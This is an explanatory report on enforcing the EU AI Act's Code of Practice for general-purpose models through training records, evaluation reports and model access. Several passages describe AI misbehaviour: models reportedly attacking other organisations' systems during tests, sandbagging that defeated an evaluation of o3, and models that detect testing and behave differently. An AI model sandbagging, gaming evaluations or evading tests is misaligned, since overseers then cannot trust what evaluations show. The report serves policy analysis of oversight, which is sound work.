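# Can the EU AI Act's Code of Practice for general-purpose models be enforced by inspecting training records and evaluation reports?

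## The AI Act, the Code of Practice and what signing changes in law

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of its articles cover AI systems, meaning finished products such as a program that ranks job applicants or a chatbot on a bank's website. Chapter V covers the models underneath such products and the companies that develop them. Most of the large developers have promised to meet their duties under that chapter by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice ("the Code"), a voluntary text of July 2025. Under the Code, they report to the European Commission on the dangers of their most capable models. The Commission has had the power to enforce the duties in Chapter V since 2 August 2026. Whether it can establish that the reports match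 the actual training and testing depends first on the reports' legal status.

### The duties and the timetable

A general-purpose AI model can perform a wide range of distinct tasks and be built into many different products. The full definition, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*, excludes models used only for research or prototyping before release. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are clear examples. In less clear cases, the European Commission looks at the amount of computation used in training, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP (single arithmetical steps, such as additions). The Commission's *General FAQ* gives an indicative threshold of 10^23 FLOP. A model's "provider" is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market, wherever that provider is based. According to the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the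 AI Act* (2024), a company that builds its model into its own product and offers that product has generally placed the model on the market too.

A stricter tier covers models with "systemic risk", meaning models so capable that they could cause large-scale harm in the EU. The Act presumes such risk when training used more than 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the first threshold, according to the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, republished by PPC Land (2025). According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a provider can contest the presumption by showing from the model's capabilities that it poses no systemic risk despite the computation used to train it. The Commission can also designate other models, and its question-and-answer document lists evaluation results, the number of users and access to tools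 among the criteria. The compute total comes from the provider's own training records, so a supervisor at first relies on the provider's calculation to determine whether the stricter duties apply.

Under Article 53, in the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, every provider must keep an up-to-date technical file on how it trained and tested the model and what the evaluations found, and must give that file to the authorities on request. It must also give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of open-source models are exempt from keeping the file and informing those companies, unless the model carries systemic risk. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) charts the four duties that Article 55 adds for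 systemic-risk models: evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (trying to make it misbehave); assess and reduce systemic risks; monitor, report and deal with serious incidents; and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The duties in both articles bind a provider whether or not it has signed the Code.

The AI Office, part of the Commission's directorate-general for digital policy, supervises these providers. National authorities enforce much of the rest of the Act, but only the Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act from 27 July 2026, restates this in its preamble.

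The duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to general-purpose models released from that day on, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) calls the year between a grace period in which providers could work with the AI Office. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced that enforcement had begun on schedule. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, though this extension mostly benefits older models because developers now replace their leading models within months. The Digital Omnibus postponed the Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028, but did not change the dates for general-purpose models.

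Inspecting a model provider can mean four different activities. Officials can read documents, such as dataset lists, training logs and safety test reports. They can question the provider, for example about a gap in a training log. They can test the model themselves, which yields evidence the provider did not write. Or they can enter the premises, examine the machines, copy files the provider did not select and talk to the staff who ran the training. Each activity is more intrusive than the one before, and a provider would generally find it harder to mislead officials at each step. Articles 91 to 93 of the Act give the Commission powers of the first three kinds over general-purpose models. The express power of entry that the European Parliament and Council added in 2026 applies to certain AI systems, not to models as such.

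### Who held the pen

People often call the Code industry-drafted, and its history makes that understandable. In November 2023, while negotiators were settling the Act, the governments of France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper that opposed binding, untested rules for large models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead. Neither the Parliament nor the Council had asked for codes of practice until then. The negotiators added them in the closing talks, of which there is no public record. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice* quotes Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, recommending the finished Code to companies with the words "Co-designed by AI stakeholders, the Code is aligned with their needs".

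Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code of Practice, as The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* reports. The AI Office chose them for their expertise and independence to serve as unpaid chairs and vice-chairs of the working groups. Most were computer scientists or researchers in AI governance; only those in charge of the copyright rules were lawyers. A majority worked at institutions outside the EU, among them Stanford, Oxford, Cambridge and universities in Montréal and Ottawa. The chairs ran the discussions, reviewed the submissions and wrote every draft. They could adopt a rule without the participants' agreement, and they adopted some that many participants had opposed. European standards bodies, by contrast, work by consensus, and the companies take part.

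The AI Office opened a consultation on the Code on 30 July 2024 and received 427 submissions. Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening session two months later. Drafts followed in November, December and March, each with a round of written and oral comment. The Commission published the final text on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the deadline in the Act.

The AI Office gave model developers access that others lacked by inviting them to dedicated workshops with the chairs. Civil society groups, academics and everyone else met the chairs live in four plenary sessions, where only a few could speak, though any participant could ask a chair for a separate meeting. The arrangement drew complaints. It has some basis in the law, since *Article 56* lets the AI Office invite providers "to participate in the drawing-up" of codes but provides only that civil society, academia and independent experts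 "may support the process". There is also a practical case for it, because only developers will have to carry out the measures and they know the technology best. However, a chair who depends on a company to learn what is feasible has few means of checking the answer.

Between the third draft of the Code, of March 2025, and the final version of July, the number of commitments for systemic-risk models fell from sixteen to ten, mostly because some were merged. Outside assessment of models and protection for whistleblowers each had a separate commitment in the March draft. In the final version both are parts of broader commitments, which makes them less prominent and easier to qualify. Risks to fundamental rights became more prominent. The March draft listed them among risks that a provider might consider, while the final text includes them in the first step of risk identification for every signatory.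 The four risks that every signatory must go on to assess are still chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

The copyright chapter was also tightened in some places and loosened in others, and one change bears directly on training records. Under the March draft, signatories were to make reasonable efforts to find out how other parties had gathered the datasets they supplied. The final chapter drops this measure and covers only the signatory's own web crawlers, the programs that collect pages for training. For pirate websites, a flat exclusion replaced "reasonable efforts", but it applies only to sites that European authorities have identified as persistent infringers, as the summary by artificialintelligenceact.eu confirms. An inspector would find the new rule easier to check because it comes with a list, though it covers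 fewer sites.

Civil society critics saw lobbying behind such changes, while several companies thought the Code far too burdensome. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, wrote that it contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to TechRepublic's *Europe's New AI Rulebook*. The members of the European Parliament who had led work on the Act complained of "intense lobbying" but judged that the compromise "retains core protections". The chairs, who are best placed to say what changed under pressure, can give little detail because each signed a confidentiality declaration that runs until July 2030 unless the AI Office releases them from it.

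The label "industry-drafted" is therefore wrong about who wrote the Code, but closer to the truth about who set its limits. The first 26 companies signed within about three weeks of publication, and a company does not accept obligations this weighty that quickly unless it has already made sure the text is tolerable. The industry's influence shows most in how much the Code leaves to the signatory. Each company writes and justifies its own criteria for what level of systemic risk is acceptable, so an official who inspects a signatory will often be checking the company's conduct against criteria the company wrote itself.

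The AI Office wrote the template for the public summary of training content itself, although the Act lists the summary among the topics for a code. As a result, every provider must use the template, whether or not it has signed the Code, while the Code is not legally binding.

### What a signature does

Under Article 53(4), a provider "may rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate that it meets its general duties. Article 55(2), also available at artificialintelligenceact.eu, uses the same words for the duties that apply to systemic-risk models. The Code has no other direct effect. A provider that prefers not to rely on it must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" and have the Commission assess them.

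Following the Code is good evidence of compliance, but the Commission can still decide in a given case that the evidence falls short. Many summaries give the Code a stronger effect, a "presumption of conformity", which the Act reserves for harmonised standards. These are technical specifications that European standards bodies draw up at the Commission's request. A company that follows one is presumed to comply with the legal duties it covers unless the authority shows otherwise. Lift and toy makers in the EU have worked this way for decades. No harmonised standard exists yet for general-purpose models, and the Act treats codes as a stopgap "until a harmonised standard is published".

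In recital 41 of the Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council wrote that codes of practice "have limited legal effect, and in particular do not grant a presumption of conformity". They also amended Article 56(6) of the AI Act. Under the 2024 text, the Commission could give a code "general validity" across the Union through an implementing act, a binding decision that it takes together with a committee of member states. The meaning of "general validity" was unclear, but on one reading it would have made the Code the only accepted way to comply, even for companies that hadn't signed it. The 2026 text removes this option. The Commission still assesses whether a code adequately covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, and publishes the result. In doing so, it takes "utmost account" of the opinion of the AI Board, on which the member states sit. The Commission and the Board had already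 found the Code adequate on 1 August 2025.

Article 53(4) still refers to an "approved code of practice", although the amendment removed the approval procedure, and the recital cites Article 54(2) where it evidently means 55(2). Neither error should matter much, because the recital makes clear that providers can rely on a code once it has passed the adequacy assessment. More usefully, the amendment kept the last paragraph of Article 56, which allows the Commission to impose "common rules" by implementing act if the AI Office finds a code inadequate. The Commission can no longer make the Code itself binding, but it can replace it with binding rules, which gives signatories a reason to keep the Code looking adequate.

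The Commission cannot fine a company for breaking the Code alone, because breach of a code is not among the four grounds for a fine listed on the European Commission's *Article 101* page. A provider can be fined if it intentionally or negligently does any of the following: infringes the relevant provisions of the Act; fails to answer a formal request for documents or information, or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information; fails to carry out a measure that the Commission has requested; or refuses access to a model for evaluation.

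Suppose a signatory's safety framework promises to test each model for help with cyberattacks before release, and the company skips the tests. Breaking that promise is not itself an offence. The AI Office would have to argue that, without those tests, the company failed in its duty under Article 55 to evaluate the model. The Code helps the AI Office make that argument, because the company had named the tests as its way of meeting the duty and must now explain what it did instead. It might have a good answer, such as that it ran a better test.

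Suppose that the company also reported the skipped tests as done. If it did so in reply to a formal request, the second ground for a fine applies, and the AI Office need not prove that the evaluation as a whole was inadequate. It is less certain that this ground applies if the company made the false statement in a report it filed only because the Code calls for one. The words about misleading information directly follow the words about requests, and a defence lawyer would argue that they cover only replies to requests. An official who doubts a report would do well to ask for the same facts again by formal request, because this takes little effort and a false answer could then be fined.

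Signing also affects how fines are set, because the Commission must take account of commitments made in codes of practice when it decides the amount. The Act does not specify whether those commitments should lower or raise a fine. Most commentators read the provision as a discount, and Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, expected signatories to face lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. A company that kept its commitments but still breached the Act has a fair claim to leniency, but nothing in the wording would stop the Commission from increasing the fine for a company that knowingly broke a commitment. No court has ruled on the question.

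### Who signed, and how the Commission treats the rest

Euronews (2025) reported that the first list of signatories, of 1 August 2025, had about 26 companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Anthropic also signed. A copy of the list that the European Commission published in April 2026 had 28 names. By September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21, after eight names were removed and one was added. None of the eight was a major model developer. The number of signatories is a poor measure of the Code's reach, because the chapter on safety and security concerns only the few companies with systemic-risk models. Most of the 21 have in effect signed up only to the chapters on transparency and copyright.

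Meta signed nothing, but it remains subject to the Act in full and has to show by its own means that it complies. According to TechInformed, xAI, the developer of Grok, signed only the safety and security chapter and criticised the rest as "overreach". The Commission accepted the partial signature but said that xAI must prove compliance on transparency and copyright through "alternative adequate means". xAI has therefore promised to report on risk in the form the Code sets out, but not to complete the form in which other signatories document their datasets and computation. TechInformed also noted that no Chinese company appeared on the first list of signatories, and the well-known Chinese developers were still missing in September 2026.

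For signatories, the Commission has said that it will focus enforcement on whether they keep to the Code, and that they can expect more trust. Companies that don't sign must explain to the AI Office what they do instead, and may receive more requests for information because the Office starts out knowing less about them. Signatories also sit on a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that discusses how to apply the Code consistently. The US administration has complained that these arrangements amount to forcing American companies to sign. Companies do face real pressure to sign, though Meta's refusal suggests that a large company can resist it.

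The AI Office has the same legal powers over Google, which signed the Code, as over Meta, which refused, but it has to inspect them differently. With Google, it can go through the Code's measures and ask for the record that belongs to each. With Meta, it must first work out what an adequate alternative would look like, then check whether Meta has one. A company that refuses to sign faces more questions, but it also has some say over the terms in which it answers them.

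### A precedent in the disinformation code

A voluntary EU code has gained legal weight before. In 2018 Facebook, Google, Twitter and others signed a Code of Practice on Disinformation, which the industry had written itself and which signatories could break without legal consequence. A stricter version followed in 2022. That year the EU also adopted the Digital Services Act, which obliges very large online platforms to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their services, and lists adherence to a code of conduct as one way to do so. In February 2025 the Commission and the national regulators endorsed the disinformation code as a code of conduct under that law, with effect from 1 July 2025. The code stayed voluntary, but the Digital Services Act requires a yearly independent audit of each very large platform, and since that date the auditors have had to check whether platforms that signed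 the code keep its commitments.

Some companies anticipated the change and reduced their commitments. Twitter had left the code in May 2023. In January 2025, weeks before the endorsement, Google told the Commission that it would not build fact-checking into its search results or YouTube, although the code provided for it. Companies have reason to promise less once their promises have consequences, and the signatories of the AI code are free to do the same.

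The parallel is weaker for verification. The disinformation code carries weight because someone other than the company or the Commission audits the evidence every year. The AI Act requires no such audit of general-purpose models, and the Digital Omnibus did not add one. For the AI code's commitments to gain similar weight, compliance will have to be checked by the AI Office, through its own requests and tests, and by whatever outside evaluators the signatories let in.

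## Four answers to whether inspection can enforce the Code

There is no yearly audit, so the AI Office has to check signatories' reports itself, and people who know the Act well disagree about whether it can. The Commission expects to learn most of what it needs by talking to companies, with compulsory powers in reserve. Several safety groups think those powers will be enough if the AI Office uses them early and insists on deep access to the models. Industry wants officials to examine the models only when they can't answer a question from documents. A fourth group doubts that documents can establish what happened in training, because the companies write them.

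### Talk first, with powers in reserve

On its help desk for companies covered by the Act, the European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" its "first tool of choice" for assessing compliance. In these talks, the AI Office discusses how a provider assesses and limits systemic risk, and tries to get it to improve. The talks began during the grace period, when the Office could not yet compel answers. The Commission told companies that "in one important way, nothing changes in August" 2026, except that the talks might intensify. The Commission may turn to formal requests, tests of models and fines where the talks "are not sufficient". WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog, described this guidance as recent in August, so it was the Commission's position at about the time its powers took effect.

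There is a good case for starting with dialogue, partly because of what the Act allows. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, points out that the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with a provider before it requests access to a model, and again before it orders a remedy. If the provider offers commitments on a systemic risk in the second dialogue, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter, much as EU competition officials settle cases. Dialogue can therefore produce an enforceable obligation, probably well before a court would decide a contested case.

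Talking with providers also gives the AI Office facts it would not have known to ask for. *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*, a Financial Express article relaying Reuters, reports that in July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission, before going public, that their models had attacked other organisations' systems during tests. Reporting serious incidents is compulsory anyway, but a supervisor that fined providers after every such report would probably learn less, and later.

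The Commission has also gone beyond dialogue. In late August it sent more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, requests for information about safety and security measures, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, maintains that the EU has enough tools to deal with AI systems that escape human control.

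Dialogue is weakest when a provider has something to hide. The provider decides how much to explain, and it is harder to fine for a false answer given in dialogue than for one given to a formal request. Dialogue suits a provider that wants to comply but is unsure how, whereas it mostly gives a provider that has misreported its tests more time.

### Early use and deep access

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gave the fullest version of the next answer in April 2026, when it commented on a draft regulation on how the Commission would test models and run proceedings that could end in fines. The Act itself mentions access through an API, the connection customers use to send prompts to a model and receive its replies, and through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The draft was more specific,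 listing the model's weights (the numbers fixed by training, which anyone can use to run a copy), the machines that host the model, and every level of access that the provider's own employees have.

Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, welcomed the list on the institute's behalf because testers who can only send prompts will miss some systemic risks. He also wanted the Commission to let evaluations last as long as the model's complexity and risk require, and to have officials test a version without safeguards alongside the version on sale. A model may refuse to help with a cyberattack because it can't or because its developer trained it to decline. An evaluator who sees only the refusal can't tell which, so the refusal doesn't confirm a provider's claim that its model lacks a dangerous capability.

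While Uuk wrote about the depth of access, other groups pressed the Commission on timing. On 9 July 2026 CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, and six other European organisations sent an open letter to Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president. CeSIA's *Attachez vos ceintures* says the letter's backers include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Brando Benifei, who jointly led the European Parliament's work on the Act. CERNAI, whose director also signed, says the letter was sent to Virkkunen too and particularly concerns models with systemic risk. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the signatories urged the Commission to use its new tools "with confidence and resolve" and warned that "the credibility of the entire regime depends on penalties being used in appropriate circumstances".

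Chloé Touzet, policy lead at SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably shape enforcement for years. She wanted the message to "use the powers, actively and early" on record before the first decisions, so that nobody could dismiss it as criticism made afterwards. She thought the AI Office should focus on the few providers with the most capable models, perhaps starting with cyber risks, and should not ignore biological risks or loss of control just because there has been no visible accident. Uuk made a similar point, telling The Next Web that "companies should be taking preventive action, not merely corrective action after harm has occurred."

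The best evidence for acting early comes from the Digital Services Act. Its duties took effect for the largest platforms in August 2023, and within months the Commission opened proceedings against X, and later against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. None of the early cases produced a fine in the first year, but Christoph argues that platforms that might have treated compliance as a formality adjusted once they saw that the Commission would investigate. For the AI Act, he suggested sending requests to every signatory of the Code, so that answering questions becomes routine and does not look like an accusation. The requests of late August resemble that idea.

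Early action cannot guarantee that the answers are true. A company can reply on time, at length and in the right format, and still leave the AI Office no better informed about the training run. Christoph himself warns of "paperwork that satisfies a legal requirement without generating actionable safety information". Deep access is supposed to prevent this, so the position depends on officials being able to obtain that access and knowing how to use it.

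### Access as a last resort

Industry objects to the depth of access. CCIA Europe (2026), the European arm of a trade association for computer, communications and internet firms, responded to the same draft regulation in the same month. It asked the Commission to make clear "that model access is only a measure of last resort". It says officials should begin with documents and, if those are insufficient, test the model through an API, as a customer would. It puts deeper access, such as to weights or source code, in a separate category because it risks "exposing extremely sensitive proprietary information and trade secrets".

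This argument concerns both security and commercial secrecy, and security is the more interesting part. A developer may have spent hundreds of millions of euros on a set of weights, and a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. If the model is dangerous, its theft is a systemic risk that the Act obliges the provider to protect against. Each official, outside expert and connection with access to the weights gives an attacker one more target. CCIA Europe noted that the draft only required the Commission to "take into account" whether an expert had security protocols, when it should have made them compulsory. It also worried that a single expert could evaluate several competing companies and carry secrets from one to the next.

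The two April submissions disagree most directly about logs. The draft would let the Commission order a provider to switch off any logging that could track the officials' tests. Uuk supports this because a provider that can watch the tests could adapt the model's behaviour to them. CCIA Europe objects that security teams need logs to notice intruders, and it proposes "controlled evaluation environments" that would keep the tests confidential without switching off the logs. Both concerns are reasonable, and the proposal deserves a trial before anyone chooses between them.

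Calling evaluations a "last resort" somewhat overstates the law. By CCIA Europe's own summary, Article 92 allows them where documents are insufficient to assess compliance, "or to investigate systemic risks". The second ground applies even when the documents are sufficient. Starting with the documents, as industry prefers, also has a practical flaw, because an official decides whether they suffice by reading them, and a well-made false report will look sufficient.

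### Papers written by the inspected party

The fourth answer starts from that flaw. In November 2026, three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, sent an open letter to the European Council, where the EU's heads of state and government meet. Two members of the European Parliament, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, joined them, as did Stuart Russell. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, they argue that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU should therefore build the capacity to verify those declarations, such as those about computation and evaluation results.

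CeSIA had put it more bluntly in the summer, saying that "developers grade their own homework" against risk thresholds they choose themselves. It compared this with aviation. The European aviation safety agency's 1,389-page standard for large aeroplanes requires any single failure that could bring one down to have a probability below one in a billion per hour of flight. The agency checks compliance itself, and its own pilots take part in the test flights before an aircraft enters service, whereas no such check is compulsory for AI models.

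The November signatories' letter calls for full enforcement, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market, but their reasoning supports a conclusion they did not draw, that inspection is futile. A provider writes its own training logs, picks which tests to report and assembles the file. The documents may agree with one another and still omit an entire training run, or six attempts at a test that went worse than the reported seventh, and an official who reads the file has nothing to compare it with.

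Testing the model helps less if the provider controls the test. Uuk cites a preliminary evaluation of OpenAI's o3 in 2025 by METR, an independent evaluator. METR wrote that its set-up was "not robust to sandbagging by the model", meaning deliberate underperformance, and that it had "limited access to information about the model" that it needed to interpret the results. These limits were enough to make the evaluation inconclusive, even if nobody lied. Uuk takes the episode as a reason to give the Commission deeper access, but a sceptic could equally take it as a warning about any test whose conditions the developer sets.

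This is logically the most serious of the four positions, but it understates how hard it is to keep a large lie consistent. Engineers use training logs to find faults and plan the next run, so a company that falsified them for the Commission would need a second, accurate set for itself, and dozens of employees might know. The Commission has launched a tool that lets technology workers report violations in confidence, according to Financial Express, and an inspector could learn from a single report which file to demand. Omissions are harder to catch than forgeries, because employees may never learn that the company left a test out of its report.

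### Common ground

The four camps agree more than their letters suggest. All of them accept that inspection should start with documents and that the Commission may sometimes have to test a model itself, though CCIA Europe disputes how far such access should go. Uuk's institute and CCIA Europe also both found the draft's rules for choosing outside experts too lax. Uuk wanted experts to declare their interests publicly and to stay out of industry jobs for a year after their appointment, while CCIA Europe wanted providers to have the right to object to an expert.

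CeSIA and Russell backed both the July and the November letters, so early enforcement and independent verification are also compatible. Someone can believe that the AI Office should use every power it has and that those powers won't give it enough proof. The disagreement is over how soon officials should go from inspecting documents to examining the model itself, and how much they will learn from doing so.

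### Five questions that evidence could answer

Some of that disagreement reflects interests and temperament, which no finding will change, but much of it depends on five questions of fact or law. The legal question comes first because officials cannot use a record they are not allowed to see, however reliable it is.

The Commission can demand the technical file that every provider must keep, but it is less certain whether it can demand raw logs, records of abandoned runs and tests on models not yet released. Arab 48 reports Virkkunen as saying that the Act's rules cover the life cycle of models. The New York Times, as summarised in Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026), put the July incident at OpenAI in a "murky area", since the Act generally exempts testing before release. A ruling that the Commission can demand records from before release would strengthen the case of those who think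 its present powers are enough. If the ruling went the other way, they would have to campaign for an amendment, and the Commission would depend on what companies volunteer about the months when most of the training happens.

Even if the AI Office obtains the records, it may not be able to tie them to the run that produced the model. A method for showing that a given log belongs to a given set of weights, and that the provider has left out no computation, would answer most of the fourth group's complaint. It might also please industry if officials could apply it without taking a copy of the weights. Without such a method, officials can question a provider's computation total but not confirm it, and "documents first" becomes a much weaker safeguard than the Commission and CCIA Europe assume.

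Evaluation reports are useful for enforcement only if an outsider can reproduce the results. If officials could repeat a provider's tests through an API and get similar scores, the form of access industry prefers would be adequate for much of the work. If the scores depended on the developer's own tools, or on a version of the model without safeguards, the case for deep access would be stronger. The worst result for both positions would be a model that detects when it is being tested and behaves differently, even when evaluators have its weights. Uuk already asks for techniques that account for this possibility. If those techniques failed, more access would not make the evaluation report reliable, and the sceptics would be right to doubt testing as well as documents.

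Nuclear inspectors and drug regulators have spent decades checking records written by the parties they inspect. If they catch false records mainly by comparing documents and questioning staff, the AI Office can copy much of what they do. If they depend on weighing, sealing or sampling materials, or on entering plants unannounced, the comparison favours the fourth group, because the Act gives the Commission no express power of entry for models as such. Industry's case for keeping inspectors away from weights would be weaker if nuclear and drug inspectors have long handled valuable secrets without leaks, and stronger if secrets have leaked.

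It is unclear whether the AI Office will act. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from von der Leyen's own political family, has said that enforcement is "not on the level" he would like, as Uuk reports. There is also pressure against enforcement. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies, according to Soares. The test will come when a provider's answers first fail to satisfy the AI Office. If the Commission then tests the model, or fines the company for a misleading reply, it will have shown that its powers do back up the dialogue. If it only asks again, it will not have met the July signatories' condition for confidence, which was that the powers be used early. By late November the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their incidents, as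 Uuk notes, but that is consistent with either outcome. Outsiders may struggle to tell whether the dialogue is working. The draft regulation contained no duty to publish what evaluations find, and Uuk asked the Commission to add one.

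## What providers must record and report

All four camps accept that inspection starts with documents, so it matters which documents a provider must write, which of them reach the AI Office, and how long the provider must keep the rest. The rules are in the Act, its Annex XI and two chapters of the Code. This section follows them through the life of one systemic-risk model, starting when a company that has signed the whole Code is about to train it. The chairs who wrote the safety and security chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow it, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

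### Before and during training

The first document is a notification to the Commission. Under Article 52 of the Act, a provider must send it within two weeks of a model passing 10^25 FLOP, or of the provider learning that it will. A provider usually knows this when it reserves the computers, so the notification can arrive months before the model is finished. It must include information showing that the model meets the threshold, which in practice means the provider's own estimate of the training computation.

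The notification also sets a deadline for the Safety and Security Framework, in which the company explains how it will assess and limit systemic risks across its models. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) requires signatories to approve the Framework internally within four weeks of the notification and at least two weeks before release. They must then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. A company that uses all the time allowed will deliver the Framework about seven weeks after learning that its model would cross the threshold.

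Much of the Framework is a high-level description of risk tiers, the safeguards the company would need at each tier, and when it expects its models to reach the next one. The most useful part for an inspector is probably the list of "trigger points", the moments in development at which the company promises to run quick tests. A company might define them by date or by the amount of computation used. An inspector can later use the list to ask for the result at each point, and the company would need to explain any missing result.

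The company must review the Framework at least every twelve months once a model is on the market, and sooner if it has reason to think the Framework is failing. In the review, it records every time it did not follow the Framework, and why. An official would want to see that list, but the company only has to send the AI Office the Framework and its updates, and keeps the review until someone asks for it.

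### The file that stays with the company

Annex XI of the Act lists what the technical file that providers must keep under Article 53 must contain. Its first section applies to general-purpose models of every size and covers the training process, the data, the computation and the energy used. The second section applies only to systemic-risk models and adds evaluation results, adversarial testing and the architecture of the wider system.

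The Code turns the first section into a Model Documentation Form. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) lets signatories use another layout, but they must have recorded the same information by the day of release. The entries are short, with recommended lengths of 400 words for the whole training process, another 200 for why the company made its main design choices, and 300 for how it obtained and selected its data.

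Companies report most of the numbers, including computation, parameter count and dataset size, to two significant figures. For a very large model, this rounding leaves a wide range. A company that reports 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP may have used anything from 2.35 to 2.45 × 10^25. That range spans 10^24 FLOP, ten times the computation at which the Commission starts to treat a model as general-purpose. The company may also estimate the computation rather than measure it, provided it describes its method.

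Energy use would be a useful cross-check because the electricity bill often comes from another company. However, a provider may enter "N/A" if the owner of the computers withholds critical information it needs to estimate its consumption. The entry for proof of the model's authenticity is also weak. If the company distributes the model as a file, it can give a hash, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the file does. If customers reach the model over the internet, a web address is enough, and the address stays the same when the company replaces the model.

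The AI Office receives this information only on request. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose and cover only what is "strictly necessary" at the time. The company must keep the form up to date and retain earlier versions for ten years after the model's release, so an official could notice if a figure changed shortly after an incident. The chapter also calls for controls on the quality and integrity of the records, but it mentions only "unintended" alterations.

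Under the safety and security chapter, the company prepares longer documents for the second section of Annex XI. These describe in detail the model's architecture, how it fits into products, its evaluations and its safety measures, and the company keeps them for at least ten years after release. The company must also keep records of the main decisions in its risk assessment. It may keep these records in different places and compile them only when the AI Office asks. The chapter gives no clear retention period for them.

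The summary of training content, by contrast, is public. PYMNTS's *EU Publishes Mandatory Template for Disclosing AI Training Data* (2025) reports that the extension to August 2027 for older models also covers the summary. The form and the summary use the same categories for the origin of data, such as web crawling, user data and synthetic data, so an official can compare the two and ask about any contradiction.

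### The Model Report

The Model Report is the main account of a particular model that the AI Office receives without asking. The company must provide it by the time the model goes on the market, with only the redactions that national security law requires. The Code of Practice sets out the report's contents in Measures 7.1 to 7.5.

Measure 7.1 requires the company to describe in general terms how it developed and trained the model, what data it used, how it expects people to use the model, and how the versions on sale differ. The company must also supply the principles the model should follow and the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a user types anything. The measure does not require the company to report the computation used in training. The AI Office gets an early estimate with the notification, but has to request the form to see the final figure.

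Measure 7.2 requires the company to justify releasing the model by explaining why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, how much safety margin it left and how it made the decision. The company must also name the foreseeable conditions under which its argument would no longer hold. If the company wrote that a model was safe because the model could not complete a certain kind of cyberattack, and the model later completes one, the company has to revise the report.

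Most of the evidence comes under Measure 7.3, where the company reports "all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks". It also describes the tasks, the scoring, the elicitation (the prompting, tools and further training used to bring out what the model can do) and any comparison with human performance. The company first decides which evaluations are relevant. An official who suspects an omission can request the longer description that the company keeps on file, which must cover every evaluation conducted under the chapter.

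Along with its summary of scores and methods, the company must attach at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs for each relevant evaluation. It must also attach any particular transcripts that shaped its view of a risk. Five samples are enough to show what a test looked like, but not to check the score. If the model behaves alarmingly in one attempt out of a hundred, five random transcripts will miss it about 95 per cent of the time, and an official would need roughly 300 to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it once. The AI Office can ask for a "sufficiently large number" of further samples, and it would do well to ask routinely. However, the company draws the samples itself, and the Code has no procedure for proving that they are random.

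Measure 7.3 also requires the company to describe each safeguard and its limitations, and to compare the model's risk with safeguards in place to its risk when testers draw out its full capabilities. The company must also describe its security measures and whom they are meant to keep out, and outline its plans for developing the model over the next six months.

Measure 7.4 requires the company to include any available reports from external evaluators and security reviewers, as far as confidentiality allows, and to explain why it chose those evaluators. If it used no external evaluators, it must justify that. It may do without them if the model is no riskier than one it has already assessed, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. The Code also forbids the company from storing or analysing the inputs and outputs of an external test without the evaluator's permission. This protects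 the test, but the evaluator may then hold the only complete transcripts.

Under Measure 7.5, the company reports developments that change the broader risks, such as a new way to make models more capable or a model whose written reasoning has become harder for people to read.

The company can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith, but it must meanwhile supply an interim report with the information required by Measures 7.2 and 7.5. Until the full report arrives, the AI Office has the company's argument that the model is safe but may not have the test results or the external evaluators' reports, even though customers may already be using the model.

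### Updates and incidents after release

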